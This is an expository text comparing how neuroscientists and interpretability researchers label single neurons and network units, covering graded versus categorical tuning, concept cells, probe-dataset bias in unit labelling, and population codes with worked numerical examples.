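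Many of these neurons fire steadily even when the animal looks at a grey screen, and one visual feature raises that rate while a different one lowers it. A V4 neuron might fire more for one combination of colour and texture and less for another. For a given neuron, the ten most suppressing photographs resembled one another about as closely as the ten most exciting ones did, so the suppressing images aren't a random collection.

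To study responses between the extremes, Karantzas and colleagues measured how similar each of about 200,000 images was to each V4 neuron's most exciting image and to its most suppressing one. A linear function of these two similarities explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of the steadily firing neurons. Replacing both reference images with random ones reduced this to 4%, and replacing only one also made the prediction worse, so both contribute to it. A pair of features is still only a rough summary of such a neuron, since more than three-quarters of the variance remains unexplained.

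Other neurons behaved much more like detectors, staying close to a low baseline for most images and firing strongly for a few. For these neurons, knowing the most suppressing image added almost nothing. Karantzas and colleagues separated the two kinds by skewness, which measures how far a few high values stretch a distribution upwards, and set the threshold at 2. This classed 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) as steadily firing. But skewness varied continuously, with detector-like neurons at one end of the range and most neurons some way from it. There was no gap at 2, and the team says it chose that threshold for convenience.

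The V4 percentage is less reliable than the V1 percentage because it excludes almost half of the recorded V4 neurons, whose responses the networks did not predict well enough.

### A boundary between cats and dogs

A response can be graded and still jump at a category boundary. In *Categorical, Yet Graded*, Mur and colleagues (2012) used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to measure how two human brain regions responded to each of 96 pictures. One region responds most strongly to faces and the other to places. Pictures from a region's favored category almost always produced more activity there than other pictures did, and activity dropped sharply at the category boundary. Yet activity also differed reliably among faces and among non-faces. Each region contains a huge number of neurons, so the sharp drop may not exist in any single neuron.

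Faces also look very different from most other objects, which makes the drop hard to interpret. A purely visual response could fall steeply between a face and a shoe because few of the pictures lie in between. A better test would use intermediate pictures and a category boundary that the experimenter can move.

*Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001) describes such a test. The experimenters trained monkeys to sort computer-generated animals into "cats" and "dogs". A program blended the two in any proportion, such as 80% cat and 20% dog, and the category changed at the halfway point. Two images on opposite sides of this boundary could therefore look more alike than two on the same side.

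In 2003 Freedman, Riesenhuber, Poggio and Miller scored neurons with an index built on this idea. It compares B, the average difference in firing rate between neighbouring images across the boundary, with W, the average difference between neighbours on the same side:

index = (B − W) / (B + W)

Suppose a hypothetical neuron responds to six images that go from all cat to all dog in equal steps, at rates of 20, 19, 18, 9, 8 and 7 spikes per second. Its rate falls by 1 at each step within a category and by 9 at the step across the boundary, so the index is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A neuron whose rate fell by the same amount at every step would score 0, even if it fired much more for cats than for dogs.

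In the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, activity followed the category. The experimenters then retrained one monkey on the same images with new category boundaries, and the activity came to follow the new categories. Because the images had stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the neurons weren't just responding to a visual feature that happened to change at the old boundary, though it comes from a single retrained animal. Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2002), in *Visual categorization and the primate prefrontal cortex*, add that the monkeys' behaviour and eye movements suggested they were using several visual features at once, so the category signal probably doesn't depend on a single feature such as an ear or a tail.

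The training resembles that of an image classifier's last layer, since in both cases someone outside the system decided where the boundary would go.

### Concept cells, and what counts as a response

The most famous categorical neurons were recorded in people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for clinical reasons. This region, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, is central to memory. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but very little to other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

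No visual feature links a person's face to their written name, so a neuron's response to the name is better evidence that it represents a concept than responses to any number of photographs would be. No comparable evidence exists for face cells.

How selective these neurons look depends partly on the threshold for counting a response. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted a response only if the median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the baseline average by five standard deviations. Of 993 recorded units, 132 met this threshold for at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing.

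A hypothetical neuron might average 0.3 spikes in a period of this length before any picture appears, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its threshold would be 0.3 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.8 spikes, so a picture that reliably produced two spikes, nearly seven times the baseline, would not count as producing a response. The strict criterion makes sense because the patients saw many pictures a few times each, and a lenient one would have let in many chance results. But "responded only to Jennifer Aniston" means that only her pictures passed the criterion, and other pictures may still have changed the neuron's firing.

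Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, used another criterion. They showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and analysed 1,577 neurons. They first selected neurons that responded differently to different people. They then counted a neuron as responding to a person if its average response to that person was at least two standard deviations above its mean for all 50. This gave 155 identity neurons, of which 53 responded to one person and 102 to several, 2.5 on average.

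This criterion limits how many people a neuron can be credited with. Suppose a neuron fires at one raised rate for a share p of the celebrities and is silent for the others. In units of that raised rate, its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the raised rate reaches the threshold only if

1 ≥ p + 2√(p(1 − p)),

which requires p to be at most 0.2. A neuron that fired equally to ten of the 50 people would be credited with all ten. One that fired equally to eleven would be credited with none. The small number of people per neuron is real data, but the method couldn't have found a neuron that responded equally to half the celebrities.

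The second part of Cao's analysis keeps the firing rates. The team used a face-recognition network to place the 500 photographs on a map where similar-looking faces lie close together. They weighted each face's position by the neuron's firing rate for that face, smoothed the result, and compared it with 1,000 versions in which the rates were shuffled among the faces. The comparison shows whether a neuron's activity is concentrated in one part of the map.

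Of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, 42 responded only to people in one region of the map of faces, who therefore looked alike. In total, 417 neurons preferred some region of the map, but only 104 of them were identity neurons. The rest responded to a range of similar faces regardless of whose they were. Some of the preferences carried over to photographs of strangers. For 26 neurons, the preferred region contained new faces, and on average these neurons responded slightly more to those faces than to new faces elsewhere on the map.

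Shared appearance only partly explains these neurons' responses. Cao and colleagues compared visual similarity with how closely the patients associated the celebrities with each other, as people associate Bill Clinton with Hillary Clinton. Of 62 neurons, 16 followed appearance alone, 6 followed association alone, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither. Neurons with a visual region began to respond after 264 milliseconds, those that followed association after 387, and those that responded to a single identity after 438.

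Cao and colleagues suggest that the visual regions link features to concepts, with the brain first grouping faces by appearance and then building the representation of a person from those groups. The order of the response times fits this proposal but doesn't prove that the early neurons drive the later ones. If the proposal is right, a neuron that seems to detect one celebrity may sometimes be responding to a certain kind of face that only that celebrity had in the pictures tested.

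These regions also differ from the tuning of monkey face cells. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017) reports that those cells' firing rates rise steadily along one axis of a space of faces. A raised response within a region is closer to categorical tuning, though the region's edge still depends on appearance.

### The grandmother-cell dispute

Concept cells revived an old argument about whether the brain contains grandmother cells, each representing one person or thing. Researchers had mostly treated the idea as a joke. *About-Face*, a summary from the New York Stem Cell Foundation, notes that many people once expected a one-to-one match between cells and faces, but that nobody proved it.

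Bowers (2009), in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*, argued that researchers had rejected grandmother cells because they misunderstood the idea. He pointed to psychological models in which every word has its own unit. The unit for "work" becomes partly active when the input is "word", because the two share three letters, but it still represents only "work". The model identifies the input correctly because the unit for "word" is the most active. So a real neuron's weak response to a second person is not, by itself, evidence against its being a grandmother cell. Bowers concluded that recordings of highly selective neurons fit such models better than models that spread each item over many units.

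In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) replied that Bowers's idea of distributed representation was too narrow. Units in a distributed system can also be very selective, so finding selective neurons doesn't rule out distributed representation. They thought his account had a deeper problem, which was specifying what each dedicated unit stands for. A grandmother is also a person, a woman, a face and perhaps a retired dentist. A theory with one unit per entity needs a principle for deciding which of these gets a unit, and they found none in Bowers's account.

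Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, who had worked on the concept-cell recordings, didn't fully side with either view. In *Measuring Sparseness in the Brain* (2010), they argued that grandmother cells and distributed codes lie on a single continuum and that real data rarely allow a clean division. They proposed measuring how sparse a code is instead, meaning how few neurons respond to an item and how few items excite a neuron. These numbers have to be estimated because no patient can be shown every possible item, and the estimates allow for up to several million cells per concept.

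Much of the disagreement is about what a weak response means. Bowers treats it as a side effect of similarity between stimuli, while in a distributed code it can help represent the stimulus. The firing rates may be identical in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the cells that receive the signal use weak responses. The recordings in this dispute don't show that.

Later work hasn't settled the question. Landi et al. (2021) recorded from the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, in two rhesus monkeys as they saw faces they knew personally and faces they didn't. According to NYSCF's summary, a collection of neurons there links a face to a memory, rather than one cell per face. That rules out the crudest version of the idea, but not Bowers's, which allows many cells to represent the same person.

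### Where in the brain, and after what training

In *A Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Inferior Temporal Cortices during Visual Categorization* (2003), Freedman and colleagues recorded from both regions in monkeys that had learned to categorise cats and dogs. Category signals were stronger in the prefrontal cortex, while activity in the inferotemporal cortex was more closely related to the shape on the screen. Cromer, Roy and colleagues (2011) summarise the earlier work similarly in *Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Premotor Cortex Neuronal Activity during Visual Categorization*, saying that the inferotemporal cortex doesn't seem to favour category over physical appearance.

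This result matters for face cells because they are in the inferotemporal cortex. After months of training on a category boundary, neurons there still responded mostly to appearance, even though the monkeys were using the boundary to earn rewards. The single neurons that encoded the category were mainly at a later stage of processing.

Categorical responses do not always need training on a task. Nobody taught the epilepsy patients to match Halle Berry's photograph with her name for the experiment, though they had presumably learned the connection from films and magazines. The review *Functional organization and visual representations of human ventral lateral prefrontal cortex* describes a small group of prefrontal neurons in monkeys that fired strongly to faces and weakly or not at all to objects, scrambled faces and coloured shapes. They did so equally in monkeys with and without training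 on memory tasks.

It is harder to say whether those untrained neurons are categorical. The comparison pictures all looked very different from faces, so a neuron with a steep but graded preference could have produced the same result. Distinguishing the two would require images close to the category boundary, like the morphed cats and dogs.

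## How the choice of test inputs shapes what a unit seems to prefer

A search for a unit's preferred input can only return an input from the researcher's probe dataset. The top-ranked input may activate the unit far less than the strongest possible input would, and the ranking does not show this gap. Researchers who give the unit a single-concept label are therefore assuming that the dataset covers what the unit might respond to.

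Suppose that an invented unit C responds to parallel stripes, and that two researchers study it with different photographs.

| Wildlife photographs | Unit C | Town photographs | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 7.9 | Iron railings | 9.4 |
| Tiger | 5.2 | Pedestrian crossing | 8.6 |
| Giraffe | 1.5 | Brick wall | 3.0 |
| Lion | 0.6 | Bus | 1.1 |
| Elephant | 0.4 | Lawn | 0.2 |

A cut at the top 20% keeps one picture from each collection, so the first researcher calls C a zebra detector and the second calls it a railings detector. Each label has 100% precision and a 100% hit rate on its own collection. If the researchers pool their photographs, the same cut keeps the railings and the crossing. The threshold is now above 7.9, so the zebra counts as "off" and C no longer counts as a zebra detector, although its response to the zebra has not changed.

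A narrow set of test inputs can also make a graded unit look categorical. Without the tiger, C's response to the zebra would be five times its response to any other animal, which would look like a jump at a category boundary. Including the tiger fills part of the gap and suggests that C responds to stripes.

### Simple stimuli or natural ones

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about the visual area V1, whose neurons they had mapped for decades with bars, spots of light and gratings. In *How close are we to understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field argued that this practice had left the standard account of V1 seriously incomplete. Lecture slides by Olshausen list five problems with that account, beginning with biased sampling and biased stimuli. Sampling is biased because an electrode most easily picks up neurons with large electrical spikes. The two biases can reinforce each other,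 since an experimenter who looks for cells by waving a bar of light will mostly keep cells that respond to bars.

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends the use of simple synthetic stimuli. Older models treat a V1 neuron as a filter that fires more when the image more closely matches a small pattern of light and dark. The paper lists five kinds of behaviour that these models miss. For example, a stimulus outside a neuron's usual field of view can suppress its response, and long exposure to high contrast changes how it responds afterwards. Researchers discovered all five using synthetic stimuli rather than natural images. One attempt to fit a model directly to responses to natural scenes explained only a small part of the variation. But the model lacked the mechanisms behind these known behaviours, so its poor fit didn't show that natural scenes engage unknown mechanisms.

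Rust and Movshon's main objection to natural images is that their contents are correlated. This applies equally to photographs of buses, which also contain roads, rows of windows and large flat panels. If a neuron fires at such photographs, the experimenter can't tell whether it responds to the bus or to something that usually accompanies one. Statistical corrections for this require assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. With artificial stimuli, the experimenter can vary one property at a time. Rust and Movshon therefore recommend building models with artificial stimuli and testing them with natural ones.

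Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, took the other side in the same issue of the journal, describing growing doubt that simple stimuli alone can explain how an animal sees in real life. Rust and Movshon partly agree, accepting that natural images may be the only way to begin studying neurons in higher areas, whose circuits are unknown. The same is largely true of units in the middle of an artificial network. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly can suggest a hypothesis about what it represents, but testing that hypothesis takes images that show the bus and the road separately, and Network Dissection assigns its labels without this test.

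### What the usual face pictures left out

The usual test for a face cell compares pictures of faces with pictures of other things, each shown alone. Issa and DiCarlo, in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces* (2012), first ran this test in PL, the rearmost of several clusters of face cells, or face patches, in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex. They used ten pictures each of monkey faces, headless bodies, objects and indoor scenes. At 83% of the recording sites, faces produced more than twice the response of the other pictures, a common criterion for face selectivity. But all the faces had eyes, a nose, a mouth and an outline, so the result could reflect a preference for any of these.

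To test whether neurons were responding to a whole face or to part of one, Issa and DiCarlo showed a monkey face through a small window that jumped to a new position every 47 milliseconds, and calculated which fragments drove the earliest spikes. At 108 of 111 recording sites, the preferred region was centred in the quarter of the picture containing the eye on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. They then removed and recombined parts of the face. A face missing only this eye produced a very weak early response, though people still clearly see it as a face. A face outline containing only the eye produced nearly as strong a response as the whole face, even when the eye was in the middle. Across these pictures, the presence of something eye-like in the relevant part of the visual field predicted the response fairly well, while the presence of a face predicted it poorly.

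The cells responded to the outline as well as the eye, and their early responses to combinations of parts were close to the sum of their responses to each part. The nose and mouth contributed later, so "eye detector" would describe only about the first 40 milliseconds of the response. Issa and DiCarlo's test set was also narrow, because every follow-up experiment used the same monkey's face. But the experiment shows that a label can fit the results of the standard test and still be wrong when one part of the preferred object is removed.

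Showing objects alone can hide a preference as well as exaggerate one. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that cells in ML, the middle face patch, responded roughly eight times as strongly to isolated faces as to isolated bodies in one monkey and four times as strongly in the other. These tests suggest that bodies matter little to the cells. The experimenters then moved large photographs around the screen so that different parts of each scene fell on the cells' receptive field, the part of the visual field where a stimulus affects a cell.

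Some scenes contained the same object twice, once above a body and once elsewhere, and the cells responded more to the copy above the body. They also responded to people with baskets or paper bags over their heads. When the experimenters rotated headless bodies, the cells responded most when the place where the head would be fell on their receptive field, whichever way the body pointed. Adding a body to a visible face made no difference. Bodies affected the response only when the face was missing or ambiguous, so tests using only isolated faces or ordinary portraits would have missed this effect.

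Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, evolved images to excite each neuron instead of choosing from a fixed set, a method Bardon and colleagues later applied to face cells. The evolved images excited neurons in the inferotemporal cortex more than large numbers of natural images did. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others fitted no clear category. A search limited to photographs would have found a weaker stimulus and, in many cases, led to a neater label for what the neuron preferred. The evolving search is also limited, because it can find only images that its generator can produce.

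### How many things excite a neuron

The number of pictures matters as well as their content. Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe became famous because many responded to pictures of only one person or place in a set of about a hundred. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that fired 45% of its spikes in response to Stonehenge and the rest during 11 other pictures and the gaps between trials. Twelve pictures can't show whether such a neuron would also respond to other ruins, or to other places the patient had visited.

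Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), worked out how much a limited set can reveal. They defined sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that would make a given neuron respond. If a neuron sees S pictures and responds to each with independent probability a, the chance of exactly s responses is

P(s | a) = C(S, s) aˢ (1 − a)^(S − s)

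where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. If every value of a is equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate for a of (s + 1)/(S + 2). A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 therefore has an estimated sparseness of 2/102, or about 2%. For someone who recognises 20,000 things, that would be about 400 of them.

Waydo and colleagues combined the evidence from 1,425 units in 11 patients and got a lower figure, partly because most units responded to none of the test stimuli. The average estimate was 0.54% with a response threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, and 1.2% with a threshold of three. They assumed that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, so the lower estimate implies that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them.

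Patients saw 88 pictures per session on average. With a = 0.0054, such a neuron would have a 62% chance (0.9946⁸⁸) of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8% chance of responding to two or more. So nearly four in five of the neurons that responded at all would respond to exactly one picture, even though each had about a hundred effective stimuli outside the laboratory.

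The choice of pictures adds another bias, whose direction is less clear. The pictures showed celebrities, landmarks and relatives, chosen because the patients knew them, and familiar pictures may provoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. Electrodes also miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session. Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for both reasons. However, some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects, which would make the estimate too low. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons raised it from 0.54% to 0.9%.

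Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, suspected that repeated viewing makes neurons more selective, so they showed people the objects in a single session. The 432 neurons they recorded in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded 26% of the objects on average, almost fifty times Waydo's figure. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the two teams also differed in their patients, their pictures and their criteria for encoding. Changing the response threshold alone more than doubled Waydo's estimate. But such a large gap is a good reason not to treat "responds to 0.5% of objects" as a fixed property of these cells.

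Studies using more varied pictures have since changed the account of what such neurons prefer. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human* (2025) reports on 3,173 neurons from the same two regions, recorded over four experiments with a wide range of natural objects. These neurons responded to regions of a space of visual features, and so to groups of objects that share features. With only a few dozen pictures, such a region might contain a single picture, and the neuron would seem to respond only to the object shown. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, found that activity earlier in the visual pathway varied along axes of feature space. This code is graded and has no regions that could be mistaken for a preference for particular objects.

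### A preference that reverses

Testing with more pictures would solve the problem if each cell had one fixed tuning function. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* tested that assumption by recording from ML and from AM, a face patch further forward, while monkeys viewed 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each.

AlexNet turned every picture into a list of features, which the team condensed to 60 numbers. They then modelled each cell's response r as

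r = c · f

where f is the picture's 60 numbers and c is the cell's preferred axis, the direction in feature space that leads from weak responses to strong ones. They fitted c twice for each cell, once using only the objects and once using only the faces. If the cell applied one linear rule to everything, the two axes would match.

The axis fitted to a cell's responses to objects was almost unrelated to the axis fitted to its responses to faces. Across 151 ML cells, the weights of the two axes correlated at 0.16 on the most important dimension and −0.07 on the second. Neither axis explained any of the variation in responses to the other category. The object axes consistently pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. A face cell's responses to clocks and shoes can therefore predict that it will prefer faces, as Vinken and colleagues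 had found, but not which faces it will prefer.

The mismatch between face and object axes in the brain can't be explained by a line fitted to one kind of picture extrapolating badly to another. The team ran the same analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in the AlexNet layer that had supplied the features. These units follow a single axis by construction, and their face and object axes did correlate.

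A single curved function could still explain the mismatch, since it can slope one way among objects and another way among faces, but the timing of the responses is harder to explain this way. When the team divided the response into 20-millisecond windows, they found that the face and object axes were aligned between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis rotated away from the object axis, a change that took less than 20 milliseconds across the population. In ML, 62% of cells reversed their tuning on the two main dimensions, as did 57% in AM slightly later. The object axis stayed the same throughout.

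Averaging over the whole response can hide a reversal in a cell's preference. A cell might fire at 30 spikes per second for face P and 20 for face Q in an early window, then at 10 for P and 20 for Q in a later window of the same length. It prefers P at first and Q afterwards. Its average is 20 for both, so an experimenter who counted all the spikes together would conclude that it doesn't distinguish them.

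The later code carries finer detail about faces. Describing 90% of the variation in the population's responses took about 91 dimensions after the switch and 79 before. A decoder trained to reconstruct faces from the cells' early responses failed completely on late ones, and one trained on late responses failed on early ones. Early responses gave better reconstructions when only a few cells were used, but late responses did better with many cells. The team concludes that the cells first help to detect a face and then help to tell one face from another.

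The 100 most effective non-face pictures produced 29% more firing on average than the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces changed the axis, so strong firing didn't trigger the change. Some degraded faces also changed it despite producing weak responses. A threshold on firing rate would therefore not distinguish a cell using its general code from one that has switched to its code for faces.

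In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, who took no part in the study, argues that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has a fixed response to select stimuli. Fellow neuroscientist Johannes Fahrenfort accepts that the switch occurs but questions its purpose, suggesting that it could reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. The study attributes the switch to local circuits, partly because it happens in ML before AM, but co-author Doris Tsao told The Transmitter that the evidence isn't yet conclusive. The main analysis covers 151 of the 563 units recorded in one monkey's ML, chosen because they were face-selective and a linear model could predict their responses to some extent.

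Even so, a tuning curve for these cells needs to specify the kind of picture shown and how long after it appeared the response was measured, which most published curves don't. Reducing noise or adding more pictures of the same kind would not remove this need, because a curve measured on a million objects would still be wrong about faces.

### The same bias in artificial networks

A unit in an ordinary image classifier computes the same function every time. If two probe sets suggest different preferences, such as unit C's zebra and railings, each set shows only part of that function.

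In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They collected the sentences that activated each neuron most, drawing separately on Wikipedia, a collection of books and two datasets built around questions. The top sentences from one source often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron could appear to encode a different theme in another source. Someone who looked at only one source would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

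"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the false appearance that a neuron encodes a single, simple concept partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of possible English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to share a theme even if the direction doesn't encode it. Weighted combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weaker evidence for a label than it appears, because a direction with no simple meaning can also produce one.

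Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found something similar for images in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They applied several methods that explain a network through annotated concepts, and found that changing the probe dataset could greatly change the explanations of the same network.

Final-layer units make it possible to measure how much the choice of probe images affects accuracy, because training determines the correct label for each unit. When Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on these units, its score averaged 77% but varied widely between probe sets. The method found the right class for 46% of units with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which are tiny pictures of 100 kinds of thing. It did so for 95% with 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, the collection on which the network had learned its 1,000 classes. The two sets are the same size, so the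 difference must come from what the pictures show and how well they show it. Adding all of Broden to the ImageNet pictures raised the score by less than half a percentage point.

Newer methods create images to test a specific hypothesis about a unit. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to propose what a unit responds to, then generate or edit images to test the proposal. It could remove the zebra's stripes and check whether unit C's response dropped sharply, much as Issa and DiCarlo removed the eye. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from a finished label and checks whether they activate the unit more than control images do. This catches labels that held only for the original photographs, but it would still accept "zebra" for unit C, because generated zebras have stripes too.

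### When a broad probe set is enough

Whether a broader set removes the bias depends on the claim. To find out what a unit usually does on chest X-rays from one hospital, a large random sample of those X-rays is enough. If some kind of input makes up a fraction q of the source, the chance that n random samples contain none of it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a kind of input makes up one in 10,000 of the source, the chance that a random sample contains none of it is 37% with 10,000 inputs and 0.7% with 50,000. If the source excludes that kind altogether, a larger sample doesn't help. This is why tiny pictures of 100 kinds of thing worked so badly as test inputs for a network with 1,000 classes, and why a unit's behaviour on Wikipedia is a poor guide to its behaviour on novels.

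A unit's preferred inputs may not determine its label even when the test set includes them. If the preferred kind makes up one in 10,000 images, a set of 50,000 should contain about five. A cut at the top 0.5% keeps 250 images, so even if those five rank highest, they make up only 2% of the images kept. Collecting more images doesn't change this share, because both numbers grow in proportion. If a method instead keeps the top 20 images, the rare kind fills five of the 20 places at 50,000 images and all 20 at 200,000. In this example, enlarging the test set makes a top-20 label more accurate about the unit's strongest responses but less informative about its responses to all other inputs.

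The list of concepts also limits how accurately a researcher can name a unit. If the list includes "zebra", "railings" and "crossing" but not "stripes", unit C will get a misleading name however many photographs the researcher uses. The vertical-rails unit that Mu and Andreas found got a misleading name for the same reason. Final-layer units don't have this problem because their classes have names, which is one reason a score of 95% there may not carry over to units in the middle of a network.

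Longer concept lists help only up to a point. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people could make practical use of explanations with at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that existing methods use. Free-form descriptions don't require a list, but they still require words for what the unit prefers, and no ordinary word seems to fit some of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved.

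## What a population of graded units encodes that single labels miss

A label such as "bus detector" describes one unit, but the next layer adds up the weighted activations of many. That sum can precisely represent something that no single unit shows clearly. Neuroscientists call such a representation a population code, and their classic example comes from cells that help move a monkey's arm.

### Reading a direction from broadly tuned cells

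Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to hold a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. They recorded 282 neurons in the motor cortex that changed their activity when the arm moved. For 224 of these, or 79%, the firing rate d fitted a simple curve:

d = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction, b is a constant for that cell, and k measures how strongly direction affects its firing rate. One cell had b = 17.37 and k = 17.25. The formula gives a rate of 34.6 spikes per second for a reach in that cell's preferred direction, 26.0 for a reach 60 degrees away, and almost zero for a reach in the opposite direction. Georgopoulos and colleagues saw no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

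A cell this broad says little about direction by itself, since many different reaches produce 26 spikes per second. The team therefore combined the cells. Each one contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, as long as the difference between its current rate and b. If the rate is below b, the length is negative and the arrow points the other way. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

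P = Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in cell i's preferred direction. P pointed very close to the direction of the actual reach. Low firing rates matter as much as high ones in this sum, because a cell firing well below b is good evidence that the arm is moving away from the cell's preferred direction.

The calculation proves that an experimenter can recover the direction from the cells, but it doesn't prove that the brain adds up arrows. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) disputes the approach of assigning each neuron a movement variable. On its account, the population's activity at one moment largely determines its activity at the next, and tuning to direction is a side effect. The cosine curve has still remained useful. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*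 (2025) calls it a standard model in research on devices that let people move a cursor with their brain activity.

### Eight units and a threshold

A small example shows what a high threshold does to a code like this. Suppose that eight invented units have preferred directions 45 degrees apart on a flat circle, and that each has the activation

fᵢ(θ) = 20 + 10 cos(θ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is its preferred direction. The table gives their activations for two opposite directions.

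| Preferred direction | Activation at 20° | Activation at 200° | Either, after a cut at the top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 29.4 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 45° | 29.1 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 90° | 23.4 | 16.6 | 0 |
| 135° | 15.8 | 24.2 | 0 |
| 180° | 10.6 | 29.4 | 0 |
| 225° | 10.9 | 29.1 | 0 |
| 270° | 16.6 | 23.4 | 0 |
| 315° | 24.2 | 15.8 | 0 |

Without noise, the graded activations recover any direction exactly. Subtracting 20 from each and adding the arrows gives

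Σ 10 cos(θ − θᵢ) (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) = 40 (cos θ, sin θ)

which is an arrow of length 40 pointing in direction θ.

If all directions are equally common, the top 0.5% of a unit's activations come from 0.5% of the circle, or 1.8 degrees, so each unit is "on" only within 0.9 degrees of its preferred direction. All eight units together cover 14.4 degrees. The other 96% of directions turn on no unit, which makes even opposite directions such as 20 and 200 degrees indistinguishable. Every unit's label would still be correct, since the unit labelled "0 degrees" does respond most to 0 degrees.

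Most of this loss comes from setting the cut so high. With a cut at the top 12.5%, each unit would be on for 45 degrees, and nearly every direction would turn on exactly one unit, whose label would give the direction to within 22.5 degrees. The on-off pattern would then carry 3 bits, compared with 0.36 bits for the cut at 0.5%.

The full activation of a single unit doesn't identify the direction either, because the unit that prefers 0 degrees has the same activation at 20 degrees as at 340. Two graded units whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart can distinguish all directions if there is no noise, and the other six help when there is noise.

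### The steep part of the curve

Butts and Goldman's result that a quiet cell best encodes stimuli on the slopes of its tuning curve has a compact form for one kind of noise. Spike counts often roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A unit with an average count of f(θ) then has a Fisher information of

J(θ) = f′(θ)² / f(θ)

where f′ is the slope of the tuning curve. Fisher information measures how well a response separates a stimulus from its close neighbours. The slope is how far the average count moves when the stimulus changes slightly, and dividing its square by f compares that movement with the noise. At the peak the slope is zero, so J is zero too.

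If the activations of the eight units are average spike counts with independent Poisson noise, the population's Fisher information is the sum of the units' individual contributions. At a direction of exactly 0 degrees, the units labelled "0 degrees" and "180 degrees" contribute nothing, so all the information about small changes in direction comes from the other six. The two units 45 degrees away contribute 1.8 each, the two at 90 degrees contribute 5.0 each, and the two at 135 degrees contribute 3.9 each, for a total of about 21.4. An unbiased estimate of the direction therefore can't have a standard deviation below 1/√21.4 radians, or about 12 degrees.

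This argument applies to fine distinctions. Butts and Goldman also simulated a neuron that had to separate two opposite directions, and it was most useful when one of those directions produced its peak response. A unit's strongest responses work well for coarse distinctions like this, such as telling a bus from a beach. Telling a bus from a tram may depend on smaller differences between moderate responses.

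When noise is high, a neuron is also most informative at the peak of its tuning curve, even if it has to distinguish all directions from one another. Butts and Goldman found that a V1 neuron with an average firing rate is noisy enough for this. A population can average out some of the noise, as they showed with four wind-sensitive neurons in the cricket. These have roughly cosine-shaped curves with peaks 90 degrees apart, much like a smaller version of the eight units. At the measured noise level, each neuron added the most to the information from the other three on the slopes of its curve. With three times the noise, it added the most where its curve crossed its neighbours', and with five times the noise, at its peak. A neuron considered alone was already most informative at its peak with three times the noise.

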